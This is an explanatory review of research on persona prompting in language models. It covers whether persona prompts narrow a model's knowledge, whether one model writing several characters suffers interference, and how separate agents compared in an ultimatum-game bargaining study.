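# Can one language model play several personas at once, and do separate specialised agents do it better?

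## What it means for one model to play several personas

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, given the text so far. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the program again, until an answer or a story is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

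People often ask a language model to speak as a particular character, such as a physicist, a greedy bargainer or a shy teenager. Researchers call the character, profession or point of view a persona. People also ask one model for several personas at once, for instance to write both sides of a negotiation or to have a panel of experts discuss a problem. According to one hypothesis, this systematically works badly because each persona narrows the knowledge the model draws on, so personas that share an output interfere with each other. The proposed solution is to give each persona its own agent, meaning a model call or a series of calls with its own instructions. Whether the hypothesis is right depends partly on what a persona can be in a program that only predicts words.

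### Weights, context and persona prompts

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next word, given all the words before it. The model's weights and context determine that distribution. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that developers adjust during training until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. After training, they stay the same for every user and every question. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces the next word, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the words it has already written. To answer a physics question, for example, the model uses the knowledge of physics stored in its weights and the details of the question in its context.

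A persona prompt is text in the model's context. It only changes the probabilities of the words that follow, not the model's weights. It can be as short as "You are a mathematician.", an example from *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems. It can also be a list of instructions. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) includes instructions to stay in character even if someone asks whether the model is an AI, and to answer "within the confines of your persona".

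### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas explains why a few words of context can shift those odds so much. He imagines an encyclopedia written by a committee with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes according to their own beliefs and doesn't sign it.

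A model trained on this encyclopedia cannot end up with one coherent set of beliefs, because the text has none. The statements within any one article are consistent, though, so a model that predicts well must infer from the opening lines what type of author is probably writing, and continue accordingly. Andreas built a toy version with 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them, without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author, close to the even split in the training data. A simple classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth word of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type. He concludes that beliefs belong to the authors such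 a model imitates, and that it makes no sense to ask what the model as a whole believes about a statement.

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write the same idea as a formula, with personas in the place of authors. In its simplest form it reads:

P(next text | context) = sum over authors of P(author | context) × P(next text | author)

The first factor is how likely each author is, given the context. The second is how likely that author is to write a particular text. In an invented example, A-type authors assert a statement with probability 0.9, B-type authors with probability 0.1 and O-type authors with probability 0.5. If the context gives no hint about the author, each type has probability one third, and the model asserts the statement with probability (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. If a cue raises the probability of the A-type to 0.9 and leaves 0.05 for each of the others, the model asserts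 the statement with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.84. The cue changes how likely each author type is, but not the model's parameters or what any author would write.

The model's own output also changes that guess. If the model happens to assert the statement without a cue, Bayes' rule gives the A-type a weight of 0.6, the O-type about 0.33 and the B-type about 0.07. The probability that the model asserts a second statement with the same three probabilities is then 0.71 instead of 0.5. In this way, a persona can become more fixed over a page of text without anyone asking for it.

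Real authors respond to what is already on the page, but in the simple formula the next text depends only on who the author is. Choi and Li therefore keep the prompt in the second factor too, which becomes P(next text | context, author). Their experiments also show that naming a persona may be a weak cue. They asked Llama-2, by now an old and small model, whether it would say various statements, and counted how often its yes-or-no answers matched a target persona, across 99 personas. With no persona in the prompt, 65.5% of answers matched. Telling the model to assume the named persona lowered this to 53.9%, barely better than a coin toss. With a one-sentence description of the persona instead, the figure was 74.9%, and with three well-chosen example statements it was 88.1%.

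### Two speakers in one text

The encyclopedia has one author per article, but a dialogue has at least two speakers, so the model must match each set of beliefs to the right speaker as well as infer who is present. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the context makes it certain that a conversation has one A-type and one B-type speaker. If nothing in the model's computation ties each set of beliefs to the right name, each speaker asserts the statement from the earlier example with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the two no longer differ. If the model makes the right assignment nine times in ten, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. The speakers are then clearly distinct, though slightly closer together than the 0.9 and 0.1 they would show alone.

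Language models could keep track of who believes what, to some extent, years ago. Andreas prompted GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, with a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story made Pat a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first and then had the narrator say this was wrong, so the same output contained two incompatible beliefs, each attributed to the right person.

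In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens internally. They gave the model stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. When asked what one character believes about an object, the model first retrieves an internal tag for the state linked to that character and object, then retrieves the word the tag stands for. If the story says that one character watched the other, the model uses a further step to bring in what the watcher saw.

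The machinery exists, but it does not always govern what a character says. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested 480 short scenes in which the context contains a fact that the model's character could not have perceived. In one, the character overhears two mechanics talking in a language he does not know. Each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact, and the baseline for lucky guesses is how often replies name the twin's fact. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above that baseline, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above it. Yet when asked separately whether the character could have understood the unknown language, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes.

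The best commercial models do much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of the baseline, and only one of the six that Zhang tried, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked often. A single model therefore doesn't inevitably mix up who knows what, but its ability to keep track is fragile. Changing the layout and wording of the scene took Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 21 points. Rewriting the context to include only what the character could observe stopped the leak across all 11 downloadable models. It reduced the average over four kinds of hidden fact from 61 points to zero and hardly affected the use of facts the character was allowed to know. Zhang's scenes are short, with one hidden fact and one character answering, so they provide only indirect evidence about several personas in one output.

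### An author of many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a broader account along Andreas's lines. It compares a model after pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, to an author who can write a vast range of characters. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, such a model has to represent the beliefs and aims of both. Post-training, the later phase that turns the model into a product, then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. Marks and colleagues suspect that a model with contradictory evidence about what the Assistant is like may fail to portray any believable character. They claim no originality for the idea, name Andreas among its sources, and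 say they are unsure how completely it explains what AI assistants do.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis about personas and agents bundles three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Narrowing: a persona prompt reduces the knowledge a model can bring to bear.
2. Interference: a model plays a persona worse when it plays another one in the same output or context.
3. Separation: giving each persona its own agent removes the interference.

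Many researchers accept a weaker claim than narrowing. According to *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), another survey, role-playing elicits the knowledge in the weights that corresponds to the role. Chen and colleagues likewise report that assigned roles help on tasks that need specialised knowledge, and *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) says that a specialisation calls up expertise that a generic prompt does not. Narrowing adds that the persona makes the model's other knowledge less available. If so, a model prompted as a physicist should do worse on medieval history than the same model with no persona, whereas the weaker claim predicts only a gain in physics.

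A drop in accuracy would not be conclusive, because it could have other causes. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that an expert persona lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice exam from 71.6% to 68.0%, and suggests that persona text may push the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports a different trade-off on real user requests, where personas led to deeper expert content but looser instruction-following and more unsupported detail.

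"Knowledge a model can bring to bear" is also ambiguous, because a model may have a fact that its character doesn't state. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two personas, Alice, who is informed up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If the model switches to Bob whenever someone asks about the 2024 Olympics, it will give an honest "I don't know", even though the results are still in its weights. The forum post *implications of simulators* similarly distinguishes what a model computes from which character it selects, and cites work that recovered true answers from a model's internal activity while its output was false. Andreas describes an older experiment in which the prompt affected how often models answered truthfully. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, they gave true answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt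 attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

Developers of role-playing systems often complain that personas narrow the model's knowledge too little. In *Knowledge Boundary and Persona Dynamic Shape A Better Social Media Agent*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2024) list it as a defect that agents have world knowledge their personas should lack. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-playing across cultures, treats it as a failure when a character answers from the model's knowledge instead of declining. Together with Zhang's results, this makes it hard to believe that personas strongly narrow a model's knowledge as a general rule. A persona prompt can change which facts the model gives, but it does not reliably stop the model from using the others.

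Interference is the claim that a persona, given the same prompt and task, comes out worse when the model also plays a second persona than when it plays the first alone. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) come close to making this claim in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 write strategies for both players in a bargaining game, and suggest that producing two strategies at once is hard enough that the model "forgets" to think through all the cases. Other researchers say that switching between roles confuses the model. Zhou and colleagues use "interference" differently, to mean details of a single agent's persona that are irrelevant to what it is currently doing.

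These explanations do not all predict the same mistakes. If the problem is overload, each persona's part should leave out steps and cases, and adding any other task of similar size should do as much harm as adding a second persona. If the problem is misattribution, the parts may be complete, but the personas will become more alike or know each other's secrets. Extra tasks do not always cause overload. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) cites evidence that putting several tasks into one prompt can improve performance on every one of them.

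If separation is right, a persona with its own calls should do as well as it would alone, given the same weights and amount of text. Sreedhar and Chilton argue for separate agents based on their bargaining results, so they hold versions of both interference and separation, but they don't discuss narrowing. *One Model, Many Minds* says that teams of agents can hold several perspectives and single agents can't, then tries to give one model the same ability with a steering vector, a direction added to its internal activity. By contrast, Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that putting role-specified agents together in a network does not guarantee realistic group behaviour, which they say much research implicitly assumes will emerge.

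If a persona prompt narrows what a model can use, as the hypothesis supposes, giving the persona its own agent does not remove the narrowing, because the agent runs on the same weights with the same prompt. A physicist agent would have as little access to historical knowledge as a physicist persona in a shared conversation. Any gain must then come from a later step that combines the physicist's answer with the historian's. If narrowing were the only effect of a persona, the obvious comparison would be a single call with no persona, which avoids the narrowing altogether. Specialists on shared weights can do better than that call only if each persona also brings out something the plain model does not show, or if the exchange between agents catches errors.

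### Four things "separate agents" can mean

Claims about agents are hard to compare because "agent" can refer to several set-ups, and "one model" is just as imprecise. This section distinguishes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes | What is in view when a persona speaks | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generation | One model call writes every persona's part | All persona prompts and all parts so far | Shared |
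| Shared conversation | One model takes the roles in turn | Everything said so far in every role | Shared |
| Separate contexts | Each persona has its own calls | Its own prompt and whatever it receives from others | Shared |
| Separate weights | Each persona has its own model or its own trained add-on | Usually its own context as well | Different |

Sreedhar and Chilton compared generating both players in a single response with giving each player a separate context. In the first condition, one prompt asked for a strategy for each player and then for five rounds of play. In the second, two agents on the same model bargained by sending messages, and neither could see the biography that described the other's personality. They note that one model with all the information may tell a more coherent story, while agents that learn about each other only through what they "speak" are closer to how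 people interact in the real game. Any difference in the results could come from the hidden information, the extra calls or each agent playing only one persona, and the comparison alone cannot separate these causes.

When personas share the same weights, it makes no difference how many copies of the model run them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares a chatbot character with the magician in the film *The Prestige*, whom twins take turns playing. On this view, the context and the model's dispositions completely determine the character, so a functionally identical copy can continue the conversation without changing the character. Two "agents" that see the same prompt and the same transcript are therefore the same arrangement. Whether a multi-agent system is like this depends on what each agent sees. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven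 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, every agent has an automatically generated personality, core beliefs and field of expertise, but all the agents share the same parameters and knowledge base, and their expertise is an instruction about what to prioritise.

Chen and colleagues distinguish personas set by prompting from personas that developers train into a model, for instance using books or a character's dialogue. Training can add knowledge that no prompt would bring out, but each persona needs its own training run, and the model may forget other things. A physicist and a historian trained this way have separate weights, so they can differ in what they have learned as well as in what their prompts ask them to say.

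## Expert personas on knowledge tests

Exam scores are a good way to test whether a persona prompt narrows the knowledge a model can draw on. Researchers give a model the same questions with and without a persona and compare the number of right answers. A lower score with the persona can have three causes. The model may be unable to retrieve a fact while the persona is in force. It may be able to retrieve the fact but withhold it, or give a wrong answer because the character would. Or the persona may change how the model writes or handles a question in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

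A persona narrows the model in the hypothesis's sense only if the model loses access to knowledge. The model can score just as poorly because it withholds what it knows or adopts a style that hurts its performance, but a different instruction, or no persona at all, should be enough to undo those effects.

### Physicists, economists and toddlers

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison at the Wharton School on six models from OpenAI and Google, all now old. They used 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro. The GPQA Diamond questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65% on them. The MMLU-Pro questions cover engineering, law and chemistry, and have ten options each.

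Of the twelve prompts, one had no persona, and eight told the model to act as a world-class expert in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three used personas with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The models answered each question 25 times per prompt, because their output is partly random and a single right answer can be luck.

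Matching the expert persona to the subject did not reliably help. On GPQA, no expert persona significantly raised any model's score, even when its field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert persona, and nine comparisons showed significantly lower scores than the prompt with no persona. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained from the expert personas, by almost nine percentage points with the engineer. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. These results also count against the weaker claim that a role brings out the matching expertise, at least on exam questions of this kind.

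Narrowing predicts that an expert in the wrong field should do worse than one in the right field. Mismatched experts did sometimes lower scores. In the most striking case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to be an expert in an unrelated field and declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, typically saying that it lacked the relevant expertise. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, this alone limits the average score to 58%, however much physics the model can retrieve. The natural interpretation is that the model recognised the question as outside its assigned field and withheld an answer to stay in character, so we can infer little from its refusals about whether it could have answered.

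The low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse as a toddler, child or layperson, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. These lower scores could equally mean that the model lost access to its knowledge or that it withheld answers to play the role, as a good actor would. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher as a young child than with no persona, which Basil and colleagues attribute to a quirk of that model. They also warn that a prompt can greatly improve results on some questions and worsen them on others while barely changing the average.

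### The wrong field costs little, and so can the wrong name cost a lot

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study in *Principled Personas*, testing nine downloadable models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They first reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, and some had no condition without a persona, so they could not show what the persona contributed.

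The effect of an expert persona is measured as the score with the persona minus the score without it. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, this difference was positive or not significant in 78% to 100% of tasks, and in most of those it was not significant. Llama-3.1-70B did best, using personas that another model had tailored to each question, such as an expert in abstract algebra instead of an expert in mathematics. It improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27b got worse on 22% of tasks when its experts were narrower still, and improved on half as many.

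A tailored persona also contains a hint, because another model has read the question and written down what it is about. The gain may come from that hint rather than from the role, which could explain why fixed expert personas, such as those Basil and colleagues used, did not produce it.

The same data give a fairly direct estimate of narrowing. The quantity of interest is how much more an expert in the wrong field loses than an expert in the right one:

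penalty for the wrong field = (matching expert − no persona) − (unrelated expert − no persona)

The score with no persona cancels out, leaving the matching expert's score minus the unrelated expert's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimate that scores rise by 0.2 percentage points from an unrelated field to a related one, and by another 0.2 from a related field to the matching one, so the full penalty is about 0.4 points. This is an average, and scores followed the expected order in 14% to 40% of tasks, depending on the model, and more often in larger models. Still, such a small penalty is hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona makes most knowledge outside its field unavailable.

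Irrelevant details lowered scores more. The researchers told the models that they had a name such as Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was, for example, green. In 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, at least one such persona significantly lowered the score, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. This measure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical one, but names and colours also lowered scores on average.

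These drops look like a simple case of style lowering accuracy, where the model is sensitive to any text placed before the question. The name Gustavo is unlikely to narrow a model's knowledge of mathematics. A physicist persona that lowers history scores is therefore evidence for narrowing only if it lowers them more than an irrelevant persona does, and more than it lowers physics scores.

Two prompting methods made the two largest models more robust to irrelevant persona attributes but made the smaller models worse. One stated in the prompt that such attributes should not affect the quality of the answer. The other had the model answer first without a persona and then revise the answer in character.

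### Recall against instruction-following

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports the drop from 71.6% to 68.0% on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. This was the smallest drop in the paper's comparison of short and long personas, and it occurred with personas of about five tokens, hardly more than a job title. With descriptions of about 150 tokens, the score fell to 66.3%.

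Refusals cannot explain this, because the researchers counted the letter the model rated most probable, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer. The model therefore could not decline a question or lose marks for a long-winded reply. The remaining explanations are that the model lost access to what it knows, that it leaned towards the wrong letter because the character would, or that the extra text disturbed it in some general way.

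Expert personas helped on some open-ended tasks and hurt on others. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and technology and 0.40 for reasoning, and they also helped with writing and role-play. They lowered it by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. With only ten questions per category, the smaller differences may be noise. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but the same model miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician persona. The largest gain was in safety, where a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

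The paper suggests that persona text favours instruction-following over recall because models learn these skills at different stages. They learn facts and basic reasoning in pre-training, and tone, format and refusals in post-training. Consistent with this, longer personas did more harm on MMLU and more good on safety, and models trained more heavily on such prompts moved further in both directions. The explanation is less convincing for the gain in science and technology, which surely requires facts too. The paper attributes that gain to style, since the persona leads to a more structured layout that suits the grading model.

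The detailed results make lost access seem a less likely explanation. Two of MMLU's four subject groups, the social sciences and a mixed group, had no matching expert, so the researchers used a generally helpful assistant with broad knowledge. In the full table, Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell only in these two groups. Its science and humanities scores were the same with the matching expert as without, although the paper's text reports losses in all four groups.

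With the helpful assistant persona, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy in every subject group and fell from 68.4% to 46.3% overall. Its accuracy in the social sciences dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, but fell only six points in the mixed group. The persona is a broadly knowledgeable assistant, so narrow expertise can't explain the drop. Because the prompt was identical for both groups, the collapse in only one of them looks more like a disturbed choice of answer letters than missing knowledge. The choice of persona also mattered little for this model, since the average over all twelve was 49.1%. Even replacing the developer's standard prompt with an empty one lowered accuracy by more than four points.

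The researchers used these findings to build PRISM, a system that decides for each request whether to use persona-style behaviour. The model first writes requests suited to each of twelve personas and answers each request twice, once with the persona and once without. It then compares the two answers itself, once in each order, and the persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times. The system uses the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that reproduces the persona's way of answering without the persona prompt.

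A separate part, the gate, learns from the same verdicts when to switch the adapter on. It computes

gate = σ(w · h)

where h is the model's internal state after its first layer, read at the last token of the request, w is a list of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above the adapter runs, and below that the unmodified model answers.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of safety prompts. The MMLU score was 71.7% with and without PRISM, while the average over all tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5 with it. PRISM either applies one blended adapter or uses no persona, so it does not match a physicist to physics questions or a historian to history questions. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

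Answers in ordinary prose also support the style reading. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions, with 38 expert roles in six fields. Overall quality hardly changed. The expert roles made answers more structured and more professional in tone, but harder to read and less direct. They were most useful for advice, for instance in medicine and psychology, where a structured, professional manner is part of what people want.

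### Characters who know too much

*CHARM* measures the opposite failure, in which a character knows too much, with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. It tests two abilities separately. The model first has to say whether the character knows of something, for example whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, it answers a question in the same role, such as who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. The correct choice for Shakespeare is "I cannot answer that question".

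The first two columns below give the percentage of correct responses to each kind of question. The other two give the percentage of cases where the model recognised the limit but answered anyway, for modern things such as smartphones and for people from outside the character's world.

| Model | Recognises the limit | Respects the limit | Answers anyway: modern things | Answers anyway: people from elsewhere |
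|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

Most of these models can identify what a character does not know, but they still answer questions about it when playing that character. How often this happens can vary by topic. For example, GPT-5.5 almost never lets a historical figure talk about smartphones once it has recognised the limit, but it usually answers questions about people the figure cannot have heard of.

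A model can answer wrongly in character without using knowledge the character lacks, so the researchers also checked which option it picked. GPT-5.5 recognised in 643 cases that the character would not know the person, but it still gave the true answer in 519 of them. In 510 of those, it also answered correctly when it played the person in question, so the true answers were probably not lucky guesses. In these cases, playing the character did not stop the model from using what it knew.

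GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. It recognised the limit in 588 cases but gave the true answer in only 60, and chose a false one in nearly all the others. It may not have known the facts, or been unable to recall them while playing the role, or it may have been guessing as Shakespeare would, since the prompt asked for the answer the character would most likely give. *CHARM* checks whether the model knows the fact only where it has already given the true answer, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

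When GPT-4o first had to say whether the character knew the person, and then got the concrete question in the same conversation, it correctly abstained in 80.6% of cases instead of 10.4%. The researchers caution that it may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "No". Either way, the persona was the same in both conditions, so a persona alone does not determine how much a character reveals.

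In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about US presidents. When the questions concerned the time after the figure's death, 18.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies included a claim not to know, but 93.8% included an answer, so at least 12.5% included both. In one reply, its Marie Curie character said she did not know who the 46th president was, offered to ask her husband, and then reported that it was Joe Biden.

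Zhang's scenes allow a cleaner comparison because the forbidden fact is in the context, not in the weights. When the downloadable models narrated a scene, they stated the hidden fact 95 to 97 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, compared with 82 to 87 points when they spoke as the character. Playing the character therefore suppressed very little of what the models could use. The five commercial models that rarely leaked actually withheld the fact when the character could not hear or understand it, and stated it in about 99% of cases when the character could. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the one commercial model that leaked often, more reasoning before the reply cut the leak rate for foreign speech from 26 points to 3, and the model still reported everything the character was allowed to know.

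### Lost access or imitated ignorance

Suppose a model does worse on physics questions when playing an economist than with no persona. If it answers correctly again once the persona is removed, that does little to show which explanation is right, because the weights never changed and both explanations predict the recovery. A test that distinguishes them has to keep the persona and vary something else.

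One option is to state in the prompt that the economist should answer every physics question as well as possible. If the score recovers, the model was withholding answers it knew. If the score stays low, and an irrelevant persona of the same length does no comparable harm, it becomes more plausible that the model lost access to the facts. A second option is to check whether the score falls below chance. On a test with ten options, a model that has lost the facts should still get about 10% right by guessing, so a model that reliably scores 2% must be using what it knows to avoid the right answers. A third option is to test whether the model's internal activity still carries the information while it plays the role.

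The best evidence that a role makes a model lose access to what it knows comes from Bai and colleagues, who tested models' answers and examined their internal activity. Without a role, all four models answered the questions about presidents perfectly. In a role, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4.1-nano each lost about eight points, even though the researchers excluded every reply in which the model professed ignorance. Accuracy also fell when the characters were living public figures, who could be expected to know the answers. The researchers also found that a method for reading dates from a model's internal activity worked less well during role-play. They conclude that the role distorts how the model represents time.

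The models were doing more than holding back answers to stay in character, but this falls some way short of showing that the persona cut them off from what they knew. They still got about 92% right, the loss for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was minimal, and the weaker internal signal for dates was not shown to cause the mistakes. There was also no control with an irrelevant persona. "You are Marilyn Monroe" may lower scores for reasons unrelated to dates, since a similar prompt, "Your name is Gustavo", can lower them without implying any time limit.

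In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for the loss more directly. They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin, Thucydides and Marie Curie. The model took on the assigned identity every time they asked.

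The probe's scores showed no significant difference between truths that the persona's era rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s, and truths that it accepted. If the persona had removed modern knowledge, scores should have fallen more for the rejected truths, but the estimate pointed slightly in the opposite direction. The persona did have some effect inside the model, because the probe scored false beliefs that the era held as less false than other falsehoods. But prompting changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's scores.

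Sturgeon and colleagues note that the probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, and that the truths they compared were not matched by topic. Recognising a statement as true is also easier than recalling it unprompted, so a persona could in principle impair recall without changing the probe's scores. Even so, the result fits imitation much better than a loss of knowledge.

Training a persona into the weights can have a stronger effect. After ordinary training on 300 answers in character, the model defended its persona's false beliefs in only 14% of challenges. More thorough training, on a written description of the character's outlook and the character's reflections about itself, raised this to 62%. Models trained with this method also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the probe showed signs of the same shift.

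## Two bargainers written by one model or played by two agents

Knowledge tests give a model one persona at a time, so they can't show whether two personas interfere with each other. Sreedhar and Chilton's 2024 bargaining experiment tests this more directly by comparing one model call that writes both players with two agents that play one each. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The separate agents did clearly better, but the detailed figures give little support to the idea that the single call did worse because the personas were incompatible.

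The characters played the ultimatum game, a classic economics experiment. A proposer receives some money, here $1, and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A receiver who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. In the human studies that Sreedhar and Chilton use for comparison, however, proposers most often offer 40% or 50% of the money, and receivers almost always accept. Receivers refuse about half of all 20% offers and nearly 90% of 10% offers, which costs them money but punishes the proposer. When the game lasts several rounds, refusing can also raise the next offer.

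### One reply or two agents

Each player was either fair or greedy, so there were four pairings. Sreedhar and Chilton ran ten five-round games per pairing, or 40 games for each combination of model and set-up.

The one-call version used a two-sentence prompt that named both personalities, such as a greedy proposer and a fair receiver. The model wrote both strategies and all five rounds in a single reply. The two-agent version used software adapted from Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language-model agents. Each player's hidden biography contained a line such as "Proposer is greedy." Each agent worked out a strategy and stored it in memory before the bargaining began.

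A game had to fit the personas and the human data to count as human-like. In the first round, a fair proposer had to offer between $0.40 and $0.60, and a greedy proposer had to offer less than $0.50. A fair receiver had to refuse anything under $0.40 and accept anything above it, while a greedy receiver could accept only more than $0.50. In later rounds, proposers were supposed to raise their offers slightly after a refusal, and receivers could lower their demands as the end approached.

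The table shows the percentage of games that met this standard.

| Set-up | Both fair | Fair proposer, greedy receiver | Greedy proposer, fair receiver | Both greedy | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-4, two agents | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5, one call | 30 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 42.5 |
| GPT-3.5, two agents | 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 82.5 |

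The overall gap for GPT-4 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). In some social scenes with secrets, one model that writes both characters with access to all the information does better than two separate agents, but that access did not help here.

### Gaps in the plan and greedy players who settle

Sreedhar and Chilton also graded the written strategies. A strategy was complete if it covered every situation the player could face, so a proposer needed an opening offer and a next step for both acceptance and refusal. A greedy persona's strategy was in character if it favoured the player, and a fair persona's was in character if it stayed close to an equal split.

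When one call to GPT-4 wrote the strategies for both players, all the proposers' strategies were in character but only 52.5% were complete, while all the receivers' strategies were complete but only 60% were in character. With two agents, 95% of the proposers' strategies were complete and 87.5% of the receivers' were in character. In one incomplete strategy, a greedy proposer opens with $0.10 and adds $0.05 after each refusal, but has no plan for what to do if the receiver accepts. In one out-of-character strategy, a greedy receiver accepts anything above $0.40 and settles for less as the game goes on.

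All 20 of GPT-4's failed games in the one-call version had a faulty strategy, and only five also had a mistake in the play itself. The model did not seem to confuse what the two players knew. The researchers had instead expected the single model to lose track of its strategies or of earlier rounds as the text grew longer.

They attribute the errors to writing two strategies at once. Proposers' strategies remained incomplete even when the prompt explicitly asked for a plan for both acceptance and refusal, and defining the two personalities made no significant difference. The same kinds of error appeared when the prompt asked only for strategies and not for a game.

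### Two greedy players did worst

GPT-4's one-call results don't fit the pattern we would expect if incompatible personas interfered with each other. A fair player and a greedy one should then be the hardest to write together, and two players with the same persona should be easier because whatever the persona evokes suits both. But GPT-4's best and worst pairings both had identical personas. Identical pairs succeeded in 11 of 20 games and mixed pairs in 9 of 20. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 9 and 8.

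A simpler explanation for GPT-4 is that greedy players are hard to write well, whoever they play against. If fair players never go wrong, as the perfect score for two fair players suggests, the mixed pairings imply a success rate of 50% for a greedy proposer and 40% for a greedy receiver. If their failures are also independent, both should succeed in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of games, or two out of ten. GPT-4 succeeded in one, and one or fewer successes would occur by chance about 38% of the time. For the two agents, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the actual figure was 80%.

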